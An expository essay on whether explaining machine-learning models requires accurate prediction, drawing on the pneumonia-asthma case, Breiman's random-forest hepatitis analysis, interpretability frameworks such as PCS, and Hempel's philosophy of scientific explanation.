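# Whether good explanations of machine-learning models must rest on good predictions

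## What is being predicted and what is being explained

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of writing their instructions by hand. The resulting programs, called models, forecast weather, screen medical images and estimate credit risk, often more accurately than earlier, simpler statistical formulas. Many are also too complicated for anyone to follow. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how prediction relates to explanation. Some hold that a model must predict well before anyone can draw an explanation from it. Others hold that explaining is a different task, and that good prediction does not guarantee success at it. The philosophical side of the disagreement predates machine learning and goes back at least to the 1940s, when the philosopher Carl Hempel published his theory of scientific explanation.

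Most of the dispute concerns supervised learning, which *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) breaks into its parts. Supervised learning starts with a system in the world, such as people who fall ill and recover or die. Somebody collects a dataset from it that pairs each input (a patient's age, temperature and blood tests) with its outcome (lived or died). A procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. Researchers call this adjustment "learning". The data-generating process is whatever in the world produces the outcomes. For hospital patients, that includes the disease and the patients' bodies, as well as what the staff do.

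Predictive accuracy is how well a model's outputs match the true outcomes on data not used in training. A close fit to the training data proves little, because a large enough model can memorise that data. Researchers therefore split the dataset, fit the model to the training data, and keep the test data aside until the fitting is over.

A black box is a model whose workings are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to read its reasoning directly. For a black box, people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods, including LIME and SHAP, give feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input variable contributed to an output. Faithfulness is the degree to which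 an explanation describes what the model really does. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call much the same property descriptive accuracy and distinguish it from predictive accuracy, because error can enter both when the model approximates the data and when the explanation approximates the model.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research group centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 hospitals in 23 American states. The group trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The inputs were 46 findings from around the time of admission, including age, asthma,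 blood tests and chest X-rays. The models predicted death in hospital, which occurred in about 11 percent of patients.

Even "predicts well" needs a careful definition with data like these. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) applied a program that learns if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk", to the same records. Of the 4,352 test patients, 451 died, so a program that always answered "low risk" would have been right for 89.6 percent of them. The most accurate rule set was right for 89.9 percent. But the doctors wanted about 99 percent of the patients in the low-risk group to survive. The first published rule set to meet that standard was right for only 44.6 percent of patients overall, because it put so many eventual survivors in the high-risk group. The AUC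 is a common measure that does not depend on where one draws the line between high and low risk. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who lived. Guesswork scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Rich Caruana, who trained neural networks for the project, describes what happened next in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they decided that the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the records. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. According to the doctors, this treatment worked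 so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The group's most accurate model was a neural network with roughly 600 adjustable weights. It was tiny by present standards but still a black box, and the group decided not to use it on patients. The researchers saw the asthma error in the rule learner and in a logistic regression (a standard weighted-sum formula), and inferred that the network must have learned it from the same data. Retellings often say, incorrectly, that they found the error in the network itself.

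Two decades later Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that people can read. It computes a score by addition:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ covers the joint effect of a pair of findings. The pneumonia model used ten such pairs. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^−score), and a doctor can see from a graph how much any finding adds to the score or takes away from it. The model's test AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that averages many decision trees. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as the old rule had.

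### Two questions about one number

Suppose the model gives a patient with asthma a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient without it. It does so because the asthma term is negative, and training made that term negative because patients with asthma in the records died less often than their other findings would suggest. Anyone with the model can check this explanation.

One can also ask why those patients died less often. The answer has to do with how quickly they reached a hospital and how the staff treated them there. It can't be found in the formula, because treatment was not among the 46 inputs. A reader who took the asthma term as a statement about human bodies would conclude that asthma protects people against pneumonia, the opposite of what the doctors believed. Caruana and colleagues write that their models accurately explain their own predictions but still rest on correlation,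 and that the curves would change if someone added or removed a variable and retrained the model.

Experienced doctors judged that treatment explained the lower death rate among patients with asthma, but the group did not measure the effect of treatment. Later hospital data only partly address this explanation. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* compared 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without, all in American hospitals in 2012 with pneumonia or certain other infections. After statistical adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 59 percent lower for those with asthma. But *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, by Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, found that patients with asthma were younger than the others and died about as often. Neither comparison shows what would have happened to the same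 people without hospital care.

A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know the probability that a patient with given findings would die if cared for at home. The model estimates the probability of death given the same findings and the care that hospitals gave such patients. Cooper and colleagues recognized this difference and stated the assumption needed to bridge it, which is that an inpatient with a very low probability of death would also have a very low probability of death at home. This assumption looks false for patients with asthma. Cooper and colleagues added that the ideal remedy, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, would be unethical.

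Test data from the same hospitals cannot expose the problem either, because the test patients with asthma received the same prompt care. Caruana notes in his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that a model scores higher on the test set if it has learned the asthma pattern. Whether learning the pattern is a fault depends on how the model will be used. An insurer predicting how many patients will die under existing care should keep the asthma term, but a hospital deciding whom it can send home should remove or reverse it.

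We can't observe how the patients of the 1980s would have fared under different care, so comparing the two answers with the truth requires simulated patients. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated data in which older age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease raise the chance of a hospital stay. They then trained a black-box model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. On 100,000 new cases, it reached an AUC of 0.80, and its probabilities matched the actual frequencies well. Post-hoc attributions for the model showed that older patients had *lower* predicted risk. This is correct for hospital patients, because an older person may be in hospital for any number of reasons, whereas a younger one is more likely to be there because of kidney disease. But it is the opposite of age's causal effect on kidney disease. The attributions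 also ranked an insulin prescription as the most important input, although insulin has no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes causes both the prescription and the disease, and the researchers had deliberately left it out of the model's inputs.

Carriero and colleagues conclude that these methods *describe* a model and its data, and they reserve the word "explain" for causes. Other writers use these terms differently, which makes the literature harder to read. *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (2020) uses "explaining" for accounts of a model's behaviour and "interpreting" for claims about causes in the world. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) nearly reverses this, tying interpretability to the model's structure and explainability to the scientific knowledge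 that people can extract with the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton asks anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to define the term first. The phrases "explaining the model" and "explaining the world" avoid most of this confusion.

Explaining a model sometimes also explains an event in the world. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) discusses a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. Because the model determines who gets the money, explaining the model also explains why the bank refused an applicant, though not why some borrowers fail to repay.

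### Three claims

"Good explanations must rest on good predictions" can mean at least three things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

The accuracy claim is that a model can explain the world only if it predicts the world well. A model that predicted outcomes badly but correctly explained why they happened would refute this claim. Murdoch and colleagues make a weaker claim. They say that if a model poorly approximates the relationships in the data, what people extract from it is unlikely to be accurate, though it may still be useful if they check it by other means, such as a further experiment.

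The priority claim is that people should build the most accurate model they can and only then try to explain it. The statistician Leo Breiman is its best-known defender. The claim would fail if people who started with a readable model, or with a theory of the causes, regularly arrived at explanations at least as good as those of people who built the most accurate model first.

The simulation claim is that an explanation of a model is good only if it helps someone predict the model. It comes from a definition that Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* quotes with approval: interpretability is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. The claim would be false if a faithful explanation served its purpose, such as exposing a fault, without making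 people better at predicting the model.

In the simulation claim, unlike the other two, prediction means a person predicting a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A person can perfectly predict the output of a model that rates every pneumonia patient as low risk, even though the model is useless for assessing their risk. The accuracy claim also doesn't imply the priority claim. A researcher can require accuracy and still start with a readable model, then check how well it predicts, as Caruana and colleagues did in 2015.

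The accuracy and simulation claims both use the words "only if", so each states a necessary condition. A condition is necessary when nothing succeeds without it, and sufficient when it is enough by itself. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but does not start one. Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks that predictive accuracy is sufficient for explaining the world. In the asthma case, for example, the pattern that misled about causes also improved the predictions. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that high accuracy was likely to be "a necessary, but insufficient, condition" for a doctor's decision aid to improve the cost and quality of care. The disagreement is over whether accuracy is also necessary for explanations.

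## The case for predicting first and explaining afterwards

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman recommended that statisticians "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." He had spent thirteen years as a full-time consultant before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. His clients wanted predictions, such as the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles or whether a chemical compound contained chlorine. At Berkeley, he found journals full of articles that assumed a formula for how the data arose and drew conclusions from it. Few of them reported how well the formula predicted anything, and Breiman argued that this habit had led to questionable science.

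The paper's subtitle, "The Two Cultures", refers to two groups of people who analyse data. The larger group, 98 percent of statisticians by Breiman's estimate, chooses a formula such as linear regression, fits it to the data and treats the fitted numbers as information about the world. The smaller group, which included Breiman, treats the process that generated the data as unknown and looks for any function that predicts accurately from the inputs.

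### Breiman's argument

The argument starts from the truism that whatever a statistician reads off a model is a fact about the model. Breiman's example is a study of whether a university paid women less than men. A statistician there fitted a linear regression that predicted salary from gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender term was significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that if gender made no difference and the formula were correct, chance would produce a term that large less than one time in twenty. People accepted the result as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the statistician had focused on the formula without first asking whether it suited the problem or whether the data could answer the question. He did not argue that the university treated women fairly.

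A conclusion about a model applies to nature only if the model imitates nature well, so we need to measure how well it does. Breiman thought the obvious way was to check how close the model's outcome is to nature's for the same case. The model must not have been fitted to the cases used for this check.

Statisticians already had other ways to check a formula. Goodness-of-fit tests check whether the data depart from the formula by more than chance would allow, and residual plots show the gaps between fitted and observed values. Breiman thought both were too weak for data with many inputs. When he simulated data with seven inputs and bent the true relationship away from a straight line by controlled amounts, the standard tests did not reject the straight line until the bend was extreme. William Cleveland, a founder of residual analysis, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that it could not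 reveal a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. The tests also give only a pass or a fail, so two statisticians can fit different formulas to the same data, see both pass, and reach contradictory accounts of nature. Error on unseen cases can rank the two formulas because it is a number.

This reasoning supports the accuracy claim best when it compares models. Poor accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is bad, because even a perfect model of a coin toss predicts no better than a guess. But if two models use the same inputs and one makes clearly fewer errors on new cases, the worse model has missed a pattern in the data, and any account of the inputs and outcomes that relies on it will miss that pattern too. Yu and Barter (2020), in *The Data Science Process*, apply this to traditional regression, which they say is unlikely to have captured any underlying truth if it doesn't predict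 accurately. Accurate predictions don't imply that a model has captured the truth, however, as the asthma term in the pneumonia model showed.

The priority claim also needs the premise that the most accurate models are usually hard to read. Breiman's evidence came from comparing single decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and Breiman's forests let perhaps a hundred trees vote, each grown with some randomness. The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets in his comparison. The error fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent for recognising letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent for diabetes. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. If he was right, people who insist on a readable model will usually get one that imitates nature less accurately. He proposed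 that they build the more accurate model first and then probe it for information. He pointed out that physicists don't use a hard-ball model of the atom to study nuclear reactions just because the quantum equations are difficult.

Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac agreed about prediction but did not accept the premise. In a comment on the paper, he reported building a simple additive scorecard from 27 characteristics of borrowers that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 adjustable weights on test data. Breiman replied that developments in the field made Fair, Isaac an exception. Putting accuracy first also doesn't mean giving up formulas. In *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, Andrew Gelman faults Breiman for dismissing Bayesian methods, which combine data with prior assumptions about probabilities. Gelman uses them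 to make predictions without assuming that the fitted model is true.

### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. He fitted a logistic regression and a random forest, then tried each method on the variables that looked most important. To estimate the error of the full models, he held out a random tenth of the patients, fitted the model to the rest, counted its mistakes on the held-out patients, and averaged over 100 repetitions.

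| Method | Variables used | Error rate | Approximate errors in 155 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess survival | none | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest | 12 alone, or 17 alone | 14.3% | 22 |

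The usual way to find the important variables in a logistic regression is to divide each coefficient by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the coefficient is. By this test, variables 7 and 11 stood out. But a regression on those two alone predicted less accurately than guessing that everyone would survive.

A forest has no coefficients to inspect, so Breiman used a method now known as permutation importance:

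1. Grow each tree on a bootstrap sample, which means drawing 155 patients at random from the 155 and allowing repeats. On average about 37 percent of the patients do not appear in the sample.
2. Run these left-out patients through the tree and record how it classifies them.
3. Shuffle the values of one variable among the left-out patients, so that each patient gets somebody else's value. Leave the other 18 variables alone.
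4. Run the patients through the tree again and record the new classifications.
5. After growing all the trees, calculate how much the shuffling raised the error rate.

As a formula:

importance = 100 × (error after shuffling − original error) / original error

If shuffling a variable raised the error from 12 to 18 percent, its importance would be 50. The shuffled column contains the same values, but they are now assigned to patients at random. A large rise in error therefore means that the forest relied on that variable.

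Variables 12 and 17 had by far the highest scores. Either one alone gave the forest an error of 14.3 percent, and using both was no better. Breiman found that the two were highly correlated and concluded that either one supplied nearly all the predictive power by itself.

Breiman thought this also solved an older puzzle. Peter Gregory of Stanford's medical school had analysed the same patients and picked out variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. In 1983 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron drew 500 bootstrap samples from the data and repeated a similar selection on each. None of Gregory's four variables was selected in more than 60 percent of the samples, and Diaconis and Efron warned against taking his choice too seriously. Breiman argued that variables 12 and 17 can substitute for each other. Once a model contains one, adding the other improves it little, so some samples lead to 12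 being selected and others to 17. Diaconis and Efron had listed the variables chosen in ten of their samples, and seven of the ten contained either 12 or 17.

Breiman concluded from the regression's failure that a model that predicts poorly can mislead people about which variables matter. The regression made only about five fewer mistakes than someone who always guessed survival, so it had extracted little from the data, and its list of important variables deserved little trust. Without an estimate of its accuracy, people might have accepted the list.

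### How much the example proves

The gap between the forest and the full regression is about eight patients, and Breiman gave no margin of error for it. Averaging over 100 random splits reduces the effect of any one split, but not the uncertainty from having only 155 patients. Whether eight is a lot depends on how often the models disagreed, which he did not report. Suppose they disagreed about 18 patients, and the forest was right about 13 and the regression about 5. A fair coin tossed 18 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

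Logistic regression on variable 12 alone made about 24 errors, fewer than the same method with all 19 variables and only about five more than the full forest. A person can read its one-variable formula at a glance. The full regression probably did worse because it had to estimate 19 coefficients from 155 patients, not because it was simple. The comparison between the two regressions fits the accuracy claim, since the more accurate one uses only a variable that the forest ranked highly. It is weaker support for the priority claim, because although Breiman found variable 12 through the forest, an analyst who tried the 19 variables one at a time would presumably have found it too.

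Efron, commenting on the paper, questioned the choice of variables. He reported that variable 12 or 17 appeared in 60 percent of the bootstrap selections, and variable 19 in 59 percent. The bootstrap therefore gave almost no reason to prefer the correlated pair to variable 19, which the forest had not singled out. Efron asked in what sense any of the three was "important" or "not important".

Breiman admitted that the question had puzzled him and that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition. For practical purposes, he called a variable important if losing it seriously harmed prediction. He still maintained that the more accurate a model is, the more faith one can put in the variables it identifies. The hepatitis data can't show whether he was right, because nobody in the exchange knew independently what determined the patients' survival. Breiman never said what variables 12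 and 17 measure, so his readers could not judge whether the answer made medical sense. Later researchers have tested the accuracy claim on problems where more of the answer is known.

### Choosing the unseen cases

Breiman's measure of imitation also depends on which unseen cases the analyst uses. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) used data on the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. He split the men at random into two halves, trained a random forest on one half and tested it on the other. It misclassified one of the 51 men in the test half, or 2 percent. He then trained a forest on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on those with the highest, and it misclassified 12 of 51, or 24 percent. Efron suspected that the study had enrolled the men in numerical order and that its methods had changed slightly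 along the way. A random split puts men enrolled early and late in both halves, so the test error would not reveal such a change.

Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, generalizes the criticism. Cross-validation, which repeats the split between training and test data several times, assumes that the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data that matter. Kass finds this assumption suitable for many business and policy problems but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings", where a finding must hold across different experiments, instruments and even species. The statistician D. R. Cox raised a related objection in 2001, that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in their data.

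Yu and Barter accept Efron's example but think the test cases should represent the cases on which people will actually use the model, whether or not they are chosen at random. On this view, Efron's second split was the better test. Breiman's measure still works if test cases are chosen this way, but choosing them requires knowing how future cases will differ from past ones, and may require collecting data that do not yet exist. The pneumonia researchers, for example, would have needed records of comparable patients treated at home.

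### Errors between the world and the explanation

Breiman tells a story about a computer scientist who managed stock portfolios with large neural networks. To explain the networks to clients, the man fitted decision trees to their inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he said. Breiman told the story to show that interpretability was a secondary goal that one could finesse. He did not say how closely the trees matched the networks. If they matched poorly, they did not explain the system that was investing the clients' money, however good that system's predictions were.

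Murdoch and colleagues built their framework around this problem. They define an interpretation as knowledge that someone extracts from data with the help of a model, and they ask three things of it. The model must represent the world accurately (predictive accuracy), the explanation must describe the model accurately (descriptive accuracy), and the interpretation must give a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about (relevancy). A patient, a doctor and a biologist may need different accounts of the same model.

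A little arithmetic shows how errors at the two steps combine. Take an explanation that itself gives an answer for each case, as the portfolio manager's trees did, and let *d* be the share of cases on which two things give different answers. Then

d(world, explanation) ≤ d(world, model) + d(model, explanation)

Suppose a short tree summarizes Breiman's hepatitis forest and agrees with it on 90 percent of patients. The forest misclassifies about 12.3 percent of patients. If the tree disagrees with the forest only where the forest is right, the tree misclassifies about 22.3 percent, which is worse than always guessing survival. If it disagrees only where the forest is wrong, it corrects most of the forest's errors and misclassifies about 2.3 percent. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, it misclassifies about 19.8 percent. The full logistic regression does better than that, at 17.4 percent,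 and needs no summary. Importance scores don't make predictions for individual patients, so their errors can't be added up in this way. But the forest can still be wrong about the patients, and the scores can be wrong about the forest.

So an accurate model with a loose explanation can leave people worse informed than a less accurate model they can read directly. Murdoch and colleagues therefore disagree with Breiman about predicting first and explaining afterwards. They prefer a readable model whenever it reaches reasonable predictive accuracy and is relevant to the problem, because its descriptive accuracy is high from the start. One of their examples is a list of seven if-then statements that predicts strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The list, built from the records of 12,586 patients, was competitive in accuracy with other methods. For images and other complicated data,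 where readable models often predict poorly, they recommend a black box followed by post-hoc explanation.

They also want more than good average accuracy, because a model may make most of its errors on one kind of case. Breiman's error rates give a missed death and a false alarm the same weight. The right balance between predictive and descriptive accuracy depends on the purpose. Someone auditing a lending model for discrimination needs to know what the model does, even if it predicts repayment badly, so descriptive accuracy can matter more.

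Descriptive accuracy is much harder to measure. Murdoch and colleagues criticize researchers for often showing only a few hand-picked explanations that look reasonable. They suggest simulation as a partial remedy. A researcher invents a simple process, generates plenty of data from it, trains a model until it predicts new cases almost perfectly, and then checks whether the explanation method recovers the process. If it does not, the method is likely at fault, since a model that predicts so well has probably learned at least part of the process. The test therefore depends on near-perfect prediction being good evidence that a model has found the right relationships, at least in a simple simulated world.

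### Prediction as a screening test

Breiman noticed that models with nearly equal accuracy can lead to different explanations of the same data, which he called the Rashomon effect. An analyst who explains only the most accurate model may therefore be explaining an accident of the data or the training run. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, address this by screening models for accuracy and then looking for what those that pass have in common.

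The PCS framework rests on predictability, computability and stability. Predictability is a "reality check" on whether a model has anything to do with the world. Computability means that the available computers can run the analysis. Stability means that a result stays much the same when the analyst makes a different but equally defensible choice, such as resampling the data, cleaning them differently or using another type of model. It covers more than ordinary statistical uncertainty, which usually concerns only which cases happened to end up in the sample.

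The analyst first turns the scientific question into a quantity to compute, such as which variables matter most, and chooses a set of candidate models Λ. The screening step keeps the models whose prediction error is below a threshold τ:

Λ* = {λ in Λ : error(λ) < τ}

The analyst then recomputes the quantity for every remaining model on many altered versions of the data and reports the spread of results, such as the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the models give different results, the analyst interprets only what they share.

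The conclusion drawn from the hepatitis models depends on the threshold τ. If τ is 20.6 percent, the error from always guessing survival, both the full regression and the forest pass. The regression ranks variables 7 and 11 first, while the forest ranks 12 and 17 first, so the analyst has no stable ranking to report. If τ is 15 percent, the regression fails and Breiman's conclusion holds. Yu and Kumbier suggest several ways to set the threshold, including using a baseline accepted in the field or closeness to the best model. They treat the choice as a human judgment and ask analysts to publish their reasons for it along with their code.

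Yu and Kumbier argue that a causal relationship implies predictability and stability across many experimental conditions, but that these don't imply a causal relationship. Accuracy is therefore a necessary condition, as in the accuracy claim, but experiments must decide whether a relationship is causal. They use PCS to recommend which experiments to do. One of their methods, iterative random forests, searches for combinations of variables that repeatedly occur together along the branches of a forest's trees. It identified pairs of molecules that might jointly regulate genes in fruit fly embryos, and published experiments had already confirmed 80 percent of the pairs. This is good evidence that an accurate black box can lead researchers to real biology, though the figure alone doesn't show that a less accurate model would have found fewer of the pairs.

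In *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, Rewolinski and Yu (2025) extend the checks to the work analysts do before fitting any model. Their case study used records of more than 43,000 children with head injuries. Doctors want to find the few with a serious brain injury without exposing the rest to radiation from a CT scan. Nineteen students on a graduate course at Berkeley cleaned the same raw data, with the same instructions and advice from an emergency doctor. Some kept fewer than 20 percent of the variables, and others discarded the records of nearly a third of the children.

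Rewolinski and Yu applied the same published decision rule to all 19 cleaned datasets, and the rate of missed injuries ranged from 0.05 to 0.38 percent. They also resampled each student's dataset 100 times, and the results varied more between students than between resamples of any one student's data. A model's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on who prepared the data, and an analyst who screens models on a single cleaned version may keep or reject a model because of a cleaning decision.

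In their 2025 workflow, Rewolinski and Yu encourage analysts to combine several models that pass the prediction check, such as all those within a small margin of the best. They make an exception for the published head-injury rule, a decision tree with only a few steps, because they judge that combining it with other models would make it harder for emergency doctors to apply quickly and to explain to patients.

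## The view in philosophy of science that to explain is to be able to predict

Breiman wanted accurate predictions because he took them as evidence that a model imitates nature. Half a century earlier, the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) had tied explanation to prediction more closely. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, they argued that a scientific explanation and a scientific prediction are the same kind of argument, so anyone who can fully explain an event could also have predicted it. Others began attacking this idea in the late 1950s, and most philosophers had given it up by the end of the 1960s. The accounts that replaced it still connect explanation with prediction, but in different ways.

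### Explaining by deducing

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. This explanation combines facts about the thermometer with general laws about how glass and mercury conduct heat and expand, which together imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

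Hempel and Oppenheim held that every explanation of this type has the same form:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
Therefore E (the event that needs explaining)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement of what is being explained, E, must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and E must not follow without them. It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by observation or experiment. Finally, the premises must be true, not just strongly supported by evidence, because evidence changes and it would be odd to say that an explanation was once correct but no longer is. Philosophers call this account the deductive-nomological model, from *nomos*, the Greek word for law. "Model" here means a philosophical account, not a computer program.

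In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel gives an example from the seventeenth century. Lift pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet above the surface of a well. Evangelista Torricelli proposed that air has weight and presses on the water in the well. When the piston rises, there is no air inside the pump to push back, so water climbs the barrel until it presses down as hard as the air outside does. Torricelli's idea also had a consequence for mercury, which is about 14 times as dense as water:

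- Law: air pressure supports a column of liquid up to the height at which the column's own pressure equals that of the air.
- Fact: the air presses as hard as 34 feet of water.
- Fact: mercury is 14 times as dense as water.
- Conclusion: the air will support a column of mercury 34/14, or about 2.4, feet high.

Torricelli made this prediction and confirmed it by experiment. Someone who had first noticed the mercury standing at 2.4 feet and wondered why could have used the same four lines as an explanation. According to Hempel and Oppenheim, the only difference between the prediction and the explanation is whether people learn of the event before or after they put the premises together.

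Most everyday explanations don't meet this standard. Someone might say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. Hempel and Oppenheim regarded such explanations as incomplete.

The claim that explanation and prediction share one logical form became known as the symmetry thesis. In 1965 Hempel divided it into two claims, which are easier to keep apart if they have names:

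- *Explanations predict*: every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if people had known its premises in time.
- *Predictions explain*: every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation once the event has happened.

Hempel argued that an explanation must be able to predict the event it explains, but he left open whether a successful and properly argued prediction is always enough to explain an event. The first claim is related to the accuracy claim because it makes the power to predict necessary for explaining. But it concerns a single argument about a single event, whereas predictive accuracy is a model's record over many cases.

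### Predictions that explain nothing

Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a barometer's reading drops sharply. From this law and a falling reading, we can deduce that a storm is coming. The deduction has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. Salmon lists this among the standard counterexamples in his history of the debate, *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. He adds that long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the moon's position and phase but couldn't explain them. Like the barometer reading, the insulin prescription in the simulated kidney data described earlier helped predict the outcome but didn't explain it.

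Hempel discussed a similar case. Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots don't explain it. Hempel replied that we may be reluctant to call this an explanation because we doubt that the spots are always followed by measles. Perhaps injecting a little of the virus into the cheek would produce spots without the full disease. Then no law would connect the spots with the fever, and so there would be no deductive-nomological explanation. One could say the same of the barometer, whose reading would fall in a vacuum chamber whatever the weather.

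This reply defends "predictions explain" only for predictions that rest on strict laws. Hempel admitted that the spots would still usually be a reliable basis for prediction, since such injections would be extremely rare. A doctor could therefore predict well from the spots without having an explanation.

Some predictions seem not to use laws. Salmon imagines someone who has tried many figs from one tree, found them all tasteless, and warns a friend that the next one will be tasteless too. In a medical example from *Prediction in epidemiology and medicine* (Fuller 2015), the finding that most smokers in a study did not have a stroke may help us predict that a smoker called Sam won't have one, but it doesn't explain why he won't. Hempel left open whether predictions explain, partly because theorists disagreed about such inferences. Some thought that a sample could support a prediction by logic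 alone. Others thought the inference also needed an assumption about random sampling, which is itself a statistical law when stated in full and so might help to explain the result.

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole is harder to answer. Suppose a pole 10 metres tall stands on level ground, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines,

shadow = height / tan 30° = 10 / 0.577 ≈ 17.3 metres

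This explains the length of the shadow. But one can also run the calculation backwards:

height = shadow × tan 30° = 17.3 × 0.577 ≈ 10 metres

A surveyor could use the second calculation to find the height of the pole. Salmon suggests that "prediction" in the symmetry thesis should cover any inference from the known to the unknown, and on that reading the calculation is a prediction even though it isn't a forecast. It uses a true law and true facts, yet hardly anyone would say that the pole is 10 metres tall *because* its shadow is 17.3 metres long. Hempel's reply about measles doesn't help here, since the law about light is equally reliable in both directions.

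His nearest answer concerns a pendulum. The time *t* that a simple pendulum takes for a full swing depends on its length *l* and the strength of gravity *g*:

t = 2π√(l/g)

A pendulum 100 centimetres long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. One can calculate the time from the length or the length from the time, but people readily accept only the first calculation as an explanation. Hempel considered whether this is because we can change the length at will and so control the time. He found this reason questionable, because we can also change the time at will by changing the length. He concluded that common sense offered no clear grounds for deciding which deductions from laws are explanations.

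But Hempel assumed that the pendulum stays in one place. If someone takes it to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a swing takes about five seconds, but the pendulum is still 100 centimetres long. So one can change the time by changing the length but not the other way round, and this is a real difference that the formula alone doesn't contain.

### Explanations that could not have predicted

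Hempel defended the claim that explanations can serve as predictions much more firmly than the converse. He called it an "almost trivial truth" for deductive explanations, because anyone who knew the premises early enough could have deduced the event. He also supported it with a more general principle, that an acceptable answer to "why did this happen?" must show that the event was at least reasonably probable.

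The principle matters because many explanations rely on statistical laws, which don't guarantee the outcome. Hempel's main example was a patient who recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection. The explanation is that doctors gave him penicillin, and most such infections clear up quickly with it. In Hempel's account of such cases, the premises must make the outcome highly probable and use suitably specific information. If the patient was known to have a strain that resists penicillin, his quick recovery was improbable and the original explanation fails.

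In 1959 Michael Scriven produced a counterexample to this view that philosophers still discuss. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated. Salmon says about 25 percent of untreated patients develop it. The best prediction for an untreated patient is therefore that he will not get paresis, and it will be right about three times in four. But if he does get it, we explain this by his untreated syphilis, the only thing that causes it.

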